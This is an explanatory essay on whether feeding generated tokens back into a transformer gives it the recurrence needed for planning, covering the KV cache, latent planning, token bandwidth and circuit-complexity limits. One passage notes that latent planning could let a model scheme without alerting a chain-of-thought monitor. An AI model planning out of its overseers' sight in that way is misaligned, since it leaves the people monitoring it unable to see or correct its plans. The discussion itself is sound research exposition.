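# Does feeding generated tokens back into a language model give it the recurrence needed for planning?

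## How does a language model produce text, and where could a plan be held?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. To produce a paragraph, a program runs the network, picks one item, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Nearly all leading systems share one design, the transformer, which performs the same number of sequential steps on every run. Planning appears to need more than this, because it requires a way to hold on to a goal while working out how to reach it, and sometimes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. A computation is recurrent when it feeds its own state back into itself, so that the number of steps can grow without limit. Running a transformer repeatedly on its own output might make it recurrent. A fair amount of planning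 might also fit inside a single run, where nobody reading the output would see it.

### One token at a time

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and special characters such as the one for a new line. The network first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. We can picture one column per token, with the vector at the bottom and a stack of layers above it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test-case model with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

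A layer updates every column in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer derives a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds their values to the token's vector, weighting each value by how closely its key matches the query. Second, a small network inside the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each column separately. In a simplified version of the notation in DeLise and Cromelin's *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), the vector xᵢ at position i first becomes yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ′ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ), which goes up to the next layer. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's column to another. The numbers that fill the columns during a run are the model's activations, whereas its weights are set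 in training and stay the same on every run.

At the top of the last column, a final operation converts the vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in those probabilities. A sampling rule then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one, and the program appends it to the input. This process is token feedback, which *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M(Sₖ) is the token that a pass over that text yields, and ⊕ joins the token to the end.

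*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", followed by a line break. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". For simplicity, assume that each word in the second line is one token.

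The first pass covers the whole prompt, and the computer processes all its columns in parallel. The program chooses the next token using only the top of the last column, the one over the new-line token, where "His" has the highest probability. It appends "His" and starts the second pass, which computes only one new column. The earlier columns stay the same because no token attends to anything after it. The new column still uses their keys and values at every layer, so the program has kept these in the KV cache. *TokenGate* (2026) calls the pass over the prompt "prefill" and each later pass a "decoding" step. Prefill fills the cache, and each decoding step reads it and adds one entry. The second pass yields "hunger", the third "was", and the seventh "rabbit".

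### Which way information can travel

With the columns side by side and the first token on the left, the computation forms a grid. Information moves up from one layer to the next, and it moves right when attention in a later column draws on an earlier column at the same layer. It cannot move left. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer can move information down, from its later layers to its earlier ones, only by putting it into the text.

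If layer 20 of the 28-layer model computes something useful in the column over "hunger", later columns can use the result only from layer 21 up, however far along the text they are. Within its own column, the result has eight more layers to go before the vector becomes probabilities, and only one token sampled from them is fed into the next column. A path that stays inside the activations therefore runs through at most 28 layers, regardless of the text's length. A path that also passes through sampled tokens can gain another 28 layers with every token, so the couplet's seven passes allow up to 196 in a row. But each link between passes on that path carries only the choice of one token, and whether that is comparable to the state a recurrent network carries forward is a separate question.

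All this holds for the standard transformer, but some models now run the same layers more than once before they emit a token. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka) describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly released model that sends each token through a stack of 22 layers twice. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI's Astra does something similar. Raschka thinks this is highly likely, though there is no official confirmation.

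### What counts as planning

Planning here means choosing present steps in light of a later goal. A language model's steps are tokens, so it plans when text it has not yet produced affects which token it emits now. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because the word after that will be "accountant".

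Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions, both of which must hold. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a target word or idea that causes it to produce the target somewhere beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce wording that leads up to the target.

The second condition matters most because it separates planning from prediction. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a researcher could probably train a small classifier on its activations to read off several of the coming numbers, even though the sequence doesn't require a plan. Such classifiers can also pick up information that a model holds but never uses. Even a representation that the model does use may not be a plan. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may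 stop "Austin" from appearing later. But the next word would have been "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not planning, because the goal had no effect on that step.

The same problem arises with the couplet, which is closer to ordinary writing. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a model could write it. The model could improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose "rabbit" at the start and write a line that leads to that word. Both methods might produce the same couplet, so reading the output can't show which one the model used. Nainani and colleagues therefore look for a representation of the later word at an earlier position, suppress it there and let the model continue writing. They count it as planning only if the next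 token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the later word no longer appears. This test is demanding and could miss a plan that the model holds in several places at once.

Recall is harder to distinguish from planning. A model can write the steps of a well-known recipe in the right order because its training text contained them in that order. Each step contributes to the finished dish, but the model did not choose it for that reason. Lindsey and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", which it might recall from a memorised sentence or reach by first identifying the state as Texas. When they replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. They also found a memorised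 shortcut operating alongside that step.

Getting from Dallas to Austin is inference rather than planning, because no later step shapes an earlier one. But the same method can be used to test for planning. If an experimenter swaps the goal inside the model and the steps change to suit the new goal, the model was not just replaying a stored routine. The Dallas result also suggests that an answer can sometimes be both planned and recalled.

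This definition is easy to meet. A model meets it by writing "an" rather than "a" because it has already selected "accountant" as the following word. The model does not have to compare several courses of action or work out their consequences. Evidence that a model plans in this sense is therefore weak evidence that it could devise a ten-step scheme without writing anything down, which would take much more serial computation.

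### Activations, text and the cache between them

A transformer could hold a goal and the steps towards it either in its activations or in the text, which every later pass takes as its input. Planning in the activations is usually called *latent planning*. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts it with written reasoning, whose intermediate steps anyone can observe.

Levy and colleagues compare the text to a whiteboard that you use to solve a problem in a room where your memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval you may read the board and add one word. Anything you want to keep for longer has to go on the board, including at least part of any long plan. But you might do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand, so an onlooker may find the plan on the board incomplete or unreadable.

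Much of the text that current models generate is chain of thought (CoT), reasoning text that comes before the answer. Researchers first obtained it by asking models to think step by step. Developers now also train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before they answer or act. According to Korbak and colleagues, this training typically rewards the final result and does not directly supervise the reasoning text, so the text takes whatever form helps the model reach a good answer. The model produces each reasoning token in an ordinary forward pass and then takes it back in as input, just as it does with the tokens of the answer.

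The KV cache keeps the keys and values computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens draw on them, so the text is not the only thing that survives each pass, as it is in the whiteboard story. In the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found representations of "rabbit" and of a rival rhyme, "habit", at the new-line token, before the second line had begun. The representations were active only at that token, and altering them had an effect only there, but doing so changed both the last word of the line and the wording that led to it. On the simplified count above, "rabbit" appeared six passes later, and none of the six words in between named it. The plan reached the end of the line because later columns could attend to the keys and values cached at the new-line column.

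Levy and colleagues nonetheless hold that tokens are the sole carrier of information from one pass to the next, because a program could discard the cache, rerun the model on the same text and get the same activations. The cache therefore saves work but adds no information. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) similarly argues that cached keys and values contain nothing beyond the vectors from which the model computes them. This is correct as long as the full text stays in the input. However, someone reading the text could not recover "rabbit" from the first line of the couplet without running the model or examining its activations.

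The redundancy also ends once old text drops out of the input. DeLise and Cromelin gave five models a cache of only 512 positions, with each new entry replacing the oldest, and put a secret code early in the prompt. They asked for the code just after its own entry had been discarded. Choosing among four candidates, Muse Glimmer 30B was right every time and Mistral 7B 97 percent of the time, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was right 32 percent of the time, not far above chance. The remaining entries had absorbed the code while its entry was still in the cache. Remembering a code over a short gap falls far short of following a plan, but the experiment leaves little doubt that activations can carry information from one pass to later ones even when the remaining text does not contain it.

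The cache cannot add serial steps. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the vectors of earlier tokens as frozen, meaning that later passes use them but never update them. A later token can build on the "rabbit" stored in the new-line column or ignore it, but any revision has to go into the later token's own column. Because attention reads each entry at the layer that produced it, the cache also provides no route from the top of the stack to the bottom. A plan can therefore last for many tokens in the cache, but the model has to generate text to get more serial steps for working it out.

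Where a plan is held also matters for oversight. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly have one AI system watch another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A monitor can read a plan that must pass through the text, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model scheme without alerting the monitor.

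## Is token feedback the same thing as a recurrent state?

Before the transformer, the usual network for language was the recurrent neural network, or RNN. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it rewrites at every step. If xₜ is the token at step t and hₜ the state after reading it, the update rule is

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where g is a trained network that stays the same from step to step. All that an RNN retains of the earlier text is in hₜ₋₁.

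A transformer's decoding step looks much the same in the notation of *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025), which puts the KV cache in the place of the hidden state. With Cₜ for the cache after t tokens, the rule is

(Cₜ, oₜ) = f(Cₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where f is the full stack of layers and oₜ is the vector at the top of the newest column, which yields the probabilities for the next token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, conclude that a transformer is an RNN whose state gains one entry per token and has no upper limit. That description fits a transformer's memory better than its serial steps.

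| | RNN | Transformer, through the KV cache | Transformer, through token feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial steps | Grow with the length of the text | No more than the number of layers | Grow with the number of generated tokens |
| Size of the carried state | One vector of fixed size | Keys and values for every token at every layer | The text, at about 17 bits per token or less |
| Overwriting | Each step replaces the old state | None: each step only adds an entry | None: later text can only correct earlier text |

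### Where the cache differs from a hidden state

An RNN computes each new state by applying the function g to the previous state, so after a thousand tokens it has applied g a thousand times in sequence. A transformer only adds entries to its cache, and each new entry can use earlier entries only from lower layers.

Suppose a 28-layer transformer is following a chess game from a list of moves, with one token per move, and by layer 20 it has computed the position after move 10. If each update takes one layer, it can update the position at layer 21 of move 11's token, at layer 22 of move 12's token, and so on until it reaches the last layer at move 18. An RNN would overwrite the old position with each new one, so it could continue for as long as the game lasted. To follow a longer game, the transformer needs either a shortcut that doesn't go move by move or a way to write the position into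 the text.

A state of fixed size has to lose some old information to store new information. Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026) describe the trade-off in *Key-Value Means*: a transformer's growing memory slows down each successive token, whereas simplified RNNs use a fixed amount of computation per token but have limited recall. A memory that only grows is useful for planning because it keeps earlier positions, so a model that abandons a line of attack can return to one. But it also keeps outdated entries, and later columns have to distinguish them from the entries that still apply.

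Models may not use all of this memory. Oren and colleagues took transformers with about seven billion parameters and a cache of 4,096 entries, and at each step deleted the entry that received the least attention. With only 512 entries, the models predicted the text of whole books almost as well as before. They needed about half the cache to answer questions about specific details in long documents nearly as well as they did with all of it. A goal that appears once, early in a prompt, may be more like such a detail than like the gist of a book.

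### How much fits through a token

Writing the position into the text lets the model use all its layers on it again, because each sampled token enters the next pass at the first layer. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits. The vector used to choose it might have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is nearly 3,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the ratio at about 2,700, using a smaller vector and 15 bits per token.

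Sampling also commits the text to one option, even if the vector represented several. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a model must reduce every step of written reasoning to tokens in this way before it can act on that step again, and some newer designs avoid this by feeding the vector itself back.

These figures are upper limits, and the gap in practice is probably smaller. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts only the bits in each number that remain reliable despite noise and limited precision. With only one such bit per number, the vector would hold 4,096 bits, or as much as 241 tokens. The 17 bits per token is also a maximum, reached only if all tokens are equally likely, and in ordinary prose the next word is often close to certain.

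Tokens also accumulate. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of n tokens as n log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size, so 4,000 tokens of reasoning can hold as many bits as the whole 65,536-bit vector. Many useful states are far smaller. Each of a chessboard's 64 squares is either empty or occupied by one of 12 kinds of piece, so the arrangement takes at most 237 bits, or 14 tokens. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the states in its benchmark need at least 110 to 281 bits, or 7 to 17 tokens. The notes in its tests were much longer, at about 20 tokens for each component of the state, because a language model needs some redundancy to read them reliably.

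The KV cache keeps much of what the token leaves out, storing far more than 17 bits per token, but later positions can use each entry only from its own layer upwards. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) adds that the model computes these entries without knowing what will come later, and that attention can draw on only so many of them at once without losing information. So in a transformer, only the token, which carries little information, returns to the bottom layer, whereas an RNN feeds a wide hidden state back into the same network at every step.

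### Outputs that hide the state

Feeding tokens back is useful only if they contain what the next pass needs. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) argues that by default they do not. The paper distinguishes the hidden state h, which contains everything the network has worked out so far, from the output o, the single token produced from it. A computation is recurrent if it can derive each state from a few earlier states, as in hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, …, hₜ₋ₖ). An autoregressive model can use only its earlier outputs, so its rule is hₜ = g(oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₖ).

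In one of their tasks, a walker starts at position 1 on a ring of five positions and follows a list of moves, each of which is forward, backward or stay. Suppose that after each move a model writes only "True" or "False" for whether the walker is back at the start. After a "False", the walker could be at any of the other four positions. If the next move is forward, the right answer is "True" from position 5 and "False" from the other three, but the model can't tell from its last output which position the walker is in. It could if it had written "5" instead of "False". Identifying one of five positions takes only 2.3 bits, which easily fits in a token, so the problem is the model's choice of what to write.

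In this example, the model has lost work it had already done, but no information, because the list of moves is still in the text. Zhang and colleagues say that it must start again from the beginning. This is a little too strong, since the cache preserves partial results for the layers above. But once those layers run out, the model does have to work out the position again from the moves.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chain of thought supplies the missing recurrence. The model turns its hidden state into a string of tokens, and the next passes turn the string back into a hidden state. In chess, the model would describe the board before choosing a move, so that later passes could resume from the description. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise describes chain of thought as moving intermediate steps into the output when one pass has too little serial depth. Zhang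 and colleagues call the result approximate recurrence because the text may not capture everything useful in the state.

They tested this on a version of GPT-4 released before November 2023. For each task they made 50 instances, most with 10 to 20 elements, and asked the model either to answer directly or to reason step by step. They ran each instance three times and counted it as solved if any run was right. The RNN figures come from earlier experiments, in which other researchers trained RNNs separately for each task, and are only roughly comparable.

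| Accuracy in percent | RNN | GPT-4, direct answer | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position on the ring | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Whether "apple" appears an even number of times | 100 | 48 | 92 |
| Reversing a list | 62 | 0 | 88 |
| Adding large numbers | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Multiplying large numbers | 50 | 0 | 56 |
| Sorting a list | 28 | 0 | 100 |

The RNNs performed perfectly when a small state was enough and poorly when they had to store a whole list, even though they were recurrent. GPT-4's reasoning text could grow with the problem, so it provided memory as well as recurrence.

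Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of the direct answers to the transformer's fixed depth, but their evidence for this is weaker. You can find the final position on the ring by counting the forward moves and subtracting the backward ones, without following each step of the walk. A network can do most of that counting in parallel, so GPT-4 may just not have learned how. The scoring is also lenient. On a yes-or-no question such as the one about apples, three random guesses include the right answer about 88 percent of the time, so 92 percent is unremarkable. The results do support the practical claim that writing out intermediate results helped this model a great deal.

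### When is an update recurrent?

Zhang and colleagues call an architecture *recurrence-complete* if it can represent any function of the form hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, …, hₜ₋ₖ). They argue that RNNs qualify because g is a trained network, and a large enough network can approximate any such function arbitrarily closely. This guarantee covers only a single step, so small errors could still build up over many steps.

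Some designs that carry a state from token to token do not qualify. One is linear attention, which simplifies the attention formula so that a fixed-size matrix can replace the growing cache. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) gives the basic update as Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ, where S is the matrix and kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value. The state is a running total, and because each new term doesn't depend on Sₜ₋₁, a computer can work out all the terms at the same time and add them in any order. The layer therefore gains a memory but no extra serial steps. Because the matrix can hold only so much, newer versions let old contents decay or replace the value stored under a given key.

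Zhang and colleagues conclude from such cases that no architecture can be both recurrence-complete and trainable in parallel across the tokens of a text. If step t depends on the result of step t − 1, a computer has to wait for that result. Token feedback creates this dependence during generation, since no pass can begin until the program has chosen the previous token. The standard transformer inside the loop has no such dependence, which is why developers can train it so efficiently.

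### Hofstadter, LeCun and the loop

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in a 2023 interview that he had not expected "deep thinking" to emerge from a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way. He added, "that just shows that I'm naive". Language models had overturned his expectation, and he offered no argument that they must fail. His position in the interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, is milder than the view people often associate with him, that thought needs a loop and a feedforward network has none. The "strange loop" of his later work is a theory of what makes an "I". He still held to it in an interview with Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, but it doesn't settle whether a network can plan.

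One commenter on the transcript objected that generation already contains a loop. The commenter wrote that transformers "just commit to emitting a token after a fixed number of steps" and can then continue without limit. The discussion relied partly on a 2020 paper about linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running total that adds no serial steps, but the point about generation holds without that paper.

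Another reader compared a language model to someone with amnesia: "you can remember only what you said before". *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* similarly denies a hidden "mind state" and says that any concepts or strategies "are cleared at each step". The carrot couplet is a counterexample, because the "rabbit" stored at the new-line token shaped the wording of the whole next line.

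Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a more specific objection in March 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that reasoning in language models is primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". People think for longer about harder problems, and LeCun said that language models could not yet do this kind of deliberate planning. In the same answer, he acknowledged that the total computation is "proportional to number of token produced in the answer". A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers gets at least a thousand times as much computation as one that writes ten, so a fixed amount per token limits planning over a long text much less than planning in a single pass.

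LeCun replied that a language model can search only by generating many strings of tokens and picking the best, which he called "horribly inefficient". He would rather have a system improve an abstract representation of its answer and put it into words only at the end. The bandwidth figures partly support him, since each token discards most of what the vector held. But his objection is about efficiency, and it does not show that planning through text is impossible.

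LeCun still considers language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His recent argument is more about the physical world than about computation per token. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reports in *“AI教父”杨立昆* that he said in October that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand and predict physical events.

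### Having a loop and learning to use it

The list-reversal task in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that token feedback may achieve little by itself. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got none of the lists right, even though each answer was 30 to 40 words long and every token was fed back as the model generated it. When it reasoned step by step, it solved 88 percent. In a step-by-step example that the researchers reproduce, the model wrote out the new list and the remaining items after each move, while the direct answers included no such working notes. The longer text also gave the model more passes, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

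Some models have nowhere to write such notes. Protein models generate sequences from 20 amino acids, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these tokens cannot express a hidden state. Every amino acid is part of the answer, so a model that used a few of them as notes would be describing a different protein. The small number of amino acids is not really the obstacle, since four in a row allow 160,000 combinations, more than a single token allows in a vocabulary of 130,000. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) also distinguishes tokens that belong to the answer from tokens that are free to hold intermediate results.

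A language model can use the tokens it generates as memory, but it has to learn which tokens are useful to write. In pretraining, it learns to predict existing text, so it never feeds its own output back in. It can learn to imitate people's worked solutions at this stage, but it gets no practice in choosing tokens that will help its own later passes. It gets that practice when developers train it to reason, because it then generates the text itself and, as Korbak and colleagues noted, developers typically reward only the final result. The notes that this training favours needn't be complete. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) observes that written reasoning is often incomplete or selective, and the cache can supply some of what is missing if enough layers remain above the cached information to use it.

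## What can a single forward pass not compute?

A model that generates no intermediate tokens has to compute each output token with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems, including several kinds of planning, need more sequential steps as the input grows. They make such claims precise by modeling a computation as a circuit and asking how deep the circuit has to be.

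### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit computes one bit from a list of input bits. It consists of gates connected by one-way wires, with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all gates take the same time and work as soon as their inputs are ready, depth measures how long the circuit takes, and size measures how much hardware it needs. A threshold circuit also has majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

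Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a general solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Theorists usually also require the family to be uniform, meaning that a simple program can produce the circuit for any n. Without this rule, a designer could build in answers that no program can compute.

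| Class | Resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size | Did more than half of the voters choose A? |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | Is a formula made of AND, OR and NOT true for given values? |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as log n | Does a route connect two towns if every road runs both ways? |
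| NL | The same memory, plus guesses: the answer is yes if any series of guesses leads to yes | Does a route connect two towns if some roads are one-way? |
| P | A number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n | What does a given circuit output for a given input? |

Each class contains all the classes above it. Each of the last four examples is complete for its class, meaning that a simple translation turns any other problem in the class into it. So if constant-depth threshold circuits could answer the question about one-way roads, they could solve everything in NL. Nearly all theorists expect the classes to differ, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, even whether TC0 equals P is an open question.

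### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta restate this central theorem from several earlier papers. It applies to yes-or-no questions, but it also covers the choice of a token, because a token is about 17 bits and each bit is the answer to such a question. The theorem relies on three assumptions.

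The first limits each number in the activations to a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to point to any position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). With unlimited precision, a single number could store a whole book, and the theorem would not hold. With a fixed number of bits, transformers fall into AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits without majority gates, which provably can't decide a majority vote. Real models use fixed number formats, so TC0, if anything, overstates what they can compute.

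Attention must also be either softmax attention, which real models use and which gives every token some weight, or a simplified version that divides the weight equally among the best matches. Finally, the circuits must be uniform, which is a mild condition for a real model because its weights don't change with the length of the input.

The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins them together. For example, the score that compares one query with one key depends on a fixed number of values with about log n bits each, or c log n bits in total for some constant c. These bits have only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible settings, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete table of answers and look up the right one in constant depth. The same method handles the exponential in softmax, the division that turns scores into weights, and the MLP. The tables would be impractically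 large for a real model, but the theorem restricts only how fast the circuit grows with n.

The weighted sum needs something else. For the column at position i, attention computes

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

where vⱼ is the value from position j and αᵢⱼ its weight. This has as many terms as there are tokens, so a table would need exponentially many rows, and adding the terms one by one would take more depth for longer texts. Majority gates solve the problem because they can count many bits at once, and theorists have long known how to add n numbers in constant depth with them.

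All the columns and attention heads can run in parallel, which makes the circuit larger but no deeper. One layer therefore becomes a circuit of some constant depth k, and 28 layers become a circuit of depth 28k, regardless of the number of tokens. Language models stop columns from attending to later ones, but this only removes terms from the sum. The KV cache doesn't change the result either, because it only avoids repeating computation.

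TC0 is a large class, however. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and sort. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a near-converse to the theorem, that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the vectors may get wider as the text gets longer.

### What this rules out in planning, and on what condition

Suppose a planner has a list of possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. If we draw the situations as vertices and the actions as arrows, a plan is a path from the starting vertex to the goal. Deciding whether such a path exists is a problem known as directed graph connectivity. If TC0 and NL differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every graph in a single forward pass. If every action is reversible, the same conclusion requires TC0 and L to differ. These results assume that the input lists every situation. A short set of rules, such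 as those of a puzzle, can describe exponentially many situations, and planning from rules is generally harder.

Chance also makes planning harder. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to various situations with known probabilities, some situations bring rewards, and the goal is to choose actions that give the highest expected total reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is complete for P, whereas the version without chance has a fast parallel solution. Without chance, a plan is a path, and a computer can work out its two halves separately and then join them. When outcomes are random, the value of an action depends on every situation it might lead to, and the value of each situation depends on the best choices further on, so the standard method works backwards from the end, one step at a time.

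The claim about Markov decision processes is the safest of these because it requires only that TC0 differ from P, the largest class in the table. Proving that TC0 differs from NC1 would settle all of them.

AI systems have answered many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. The closest result is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November. It shows that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is not enough to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

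The 2026 results about small complexity classes prove that certain classes are equal. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists OpenAI's proof that random coin flips don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. Hoza's *NL = UL* (2026) equates NL with UL, a class that allows at most one successful series of guesses. Neither result bears on whether constant depth is enough.

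Experts disagree about how soon larger separations will follow. In late November, Fortnow wrote that the most famous one, P versus NP, "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Even that proof would leave the limits of transformers open, because it would show that some problems in NP lie outside P, while the question here is whether every problem in P can be solved in constant depth.

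Widely held conjectures can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI in October refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of a standard logic problem that theorists had relied on since 1999. It would be even more surprising if TC0 equalled P, since every efficient computation could then run at constant depth.

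Theorists have proved one limit without any such conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, without intermediate tokens, transformers whose columns can attend only backward, as in today's language models, are strictly less powerful than those whose columns can attend in both directions. They add that proving comparable limits for two-way transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

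### Three rounds instead of seven steps

Even if all these conjectures are true, following a path of seven steps does not require seven serial operations. The obvious way to check whether H is reachable from A in the chain A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H is to start at A and follow one arrow at a time, reaching H at the seventh step.

Parallel doubling joins paths along the whole chain at once. The input lists every one-step path. The first round joins each neighbouring pair, so A → B and B → C give a path from A to C, while B → C and C → D give one from B to D. Each later round joins the resulting longer paths in the same way.

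| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path found so far | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
| Furthest vertex reached from A | B | C | E | H |

The last round joins the path from A to E with the one from E to H. After r rounds, the method has found all paths of up to 2ʳ steps, so ten rounds are enough for a path of 1,000 steps and twenty for a million.

The method saves time by doing much more work. The vertices on the way to H aren't known in advance, so every round considers all 64 pairs of vertices and tries all eight vertices as a midpoint for each, which makes 512 checks per round. Following the arrows takes seven lookups in total. A person would follow the arrows, but the method suits a transformer, which can do many operations at once but has few layers to do them in.

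Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can carry out this method on any graph if its depth grows with log n. Their construction has one token for each pair of vertices and one blank padding token for each combination of a pair and a midpoint. If Bᵣ(i, j) means that a path of at most 2ʳ steps leads from i to j, each round computes

Cᵣ₊₁(i, k, j) = Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j)

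Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) = Cᵣ₊₁(i, k, j) for at least one k

In the first layer of a round, each padding token attends to the two pairs it has to join. In the second, each pair attends to all its midpoints and checks whether any of them connects it. The same two layers repeat in every round. Before the rounds, 17 layers work out which token stands for what, and after them, one layer reads off the answer. A graph with n vertices therefore takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The chain of eight would need 24 layers.

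This formula also gives the largest graph that a model of fixed depth could handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate 128 vertices for 32 layers and 2.1 billion for 80, which they consider practically unbounded. But the construction needs about n³ + n² tokens for n vertices, which is the tighter limit.

| Layers | Largest graph | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 32 vertices | 34,000 |
| 32 | 128 vertices | 2.1 million |
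| 80 | 2.1 billion vertices | About 10²⁸ |

A model that accepts 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a realistic limit, would run out of space at 63 vertices, a size that needs only 30 layers. The construction also includes some attention heads that attend to later tokens, which language models do not have. Giving each round its own block of padding later in the text would probably avoid this, but would take even more tokens. Simpler graphs need far fewer tokens. In a chain, each vertex has only one successor, so there are no midpoints to search and one token per vertex should be enough.

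### Why extra width does not replace depth

Padding tokens and wider vectors both add computation without adding serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width or number of padding tokens grows as any fixed power of n. This is because the added gates operate in parallel with the existing ones, as they do within a single layer. Unless TC0 equals NL, solving connectivity by increasing width alone would require the width to grow faster than any power of n.

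They tested the trade-off by training models on a task that resembles following five cups as someone shuffles them. Each token is one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and after each token the model must give the combined effect of all rearrangements so far. Unlike in the walk around a ring, the order of the moves matters, so counting them doesn't help. The task is complete for NC1. But any two successive rearrangements combine into one, so a model can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. In theory this takes about four layers for every doubling of the length.

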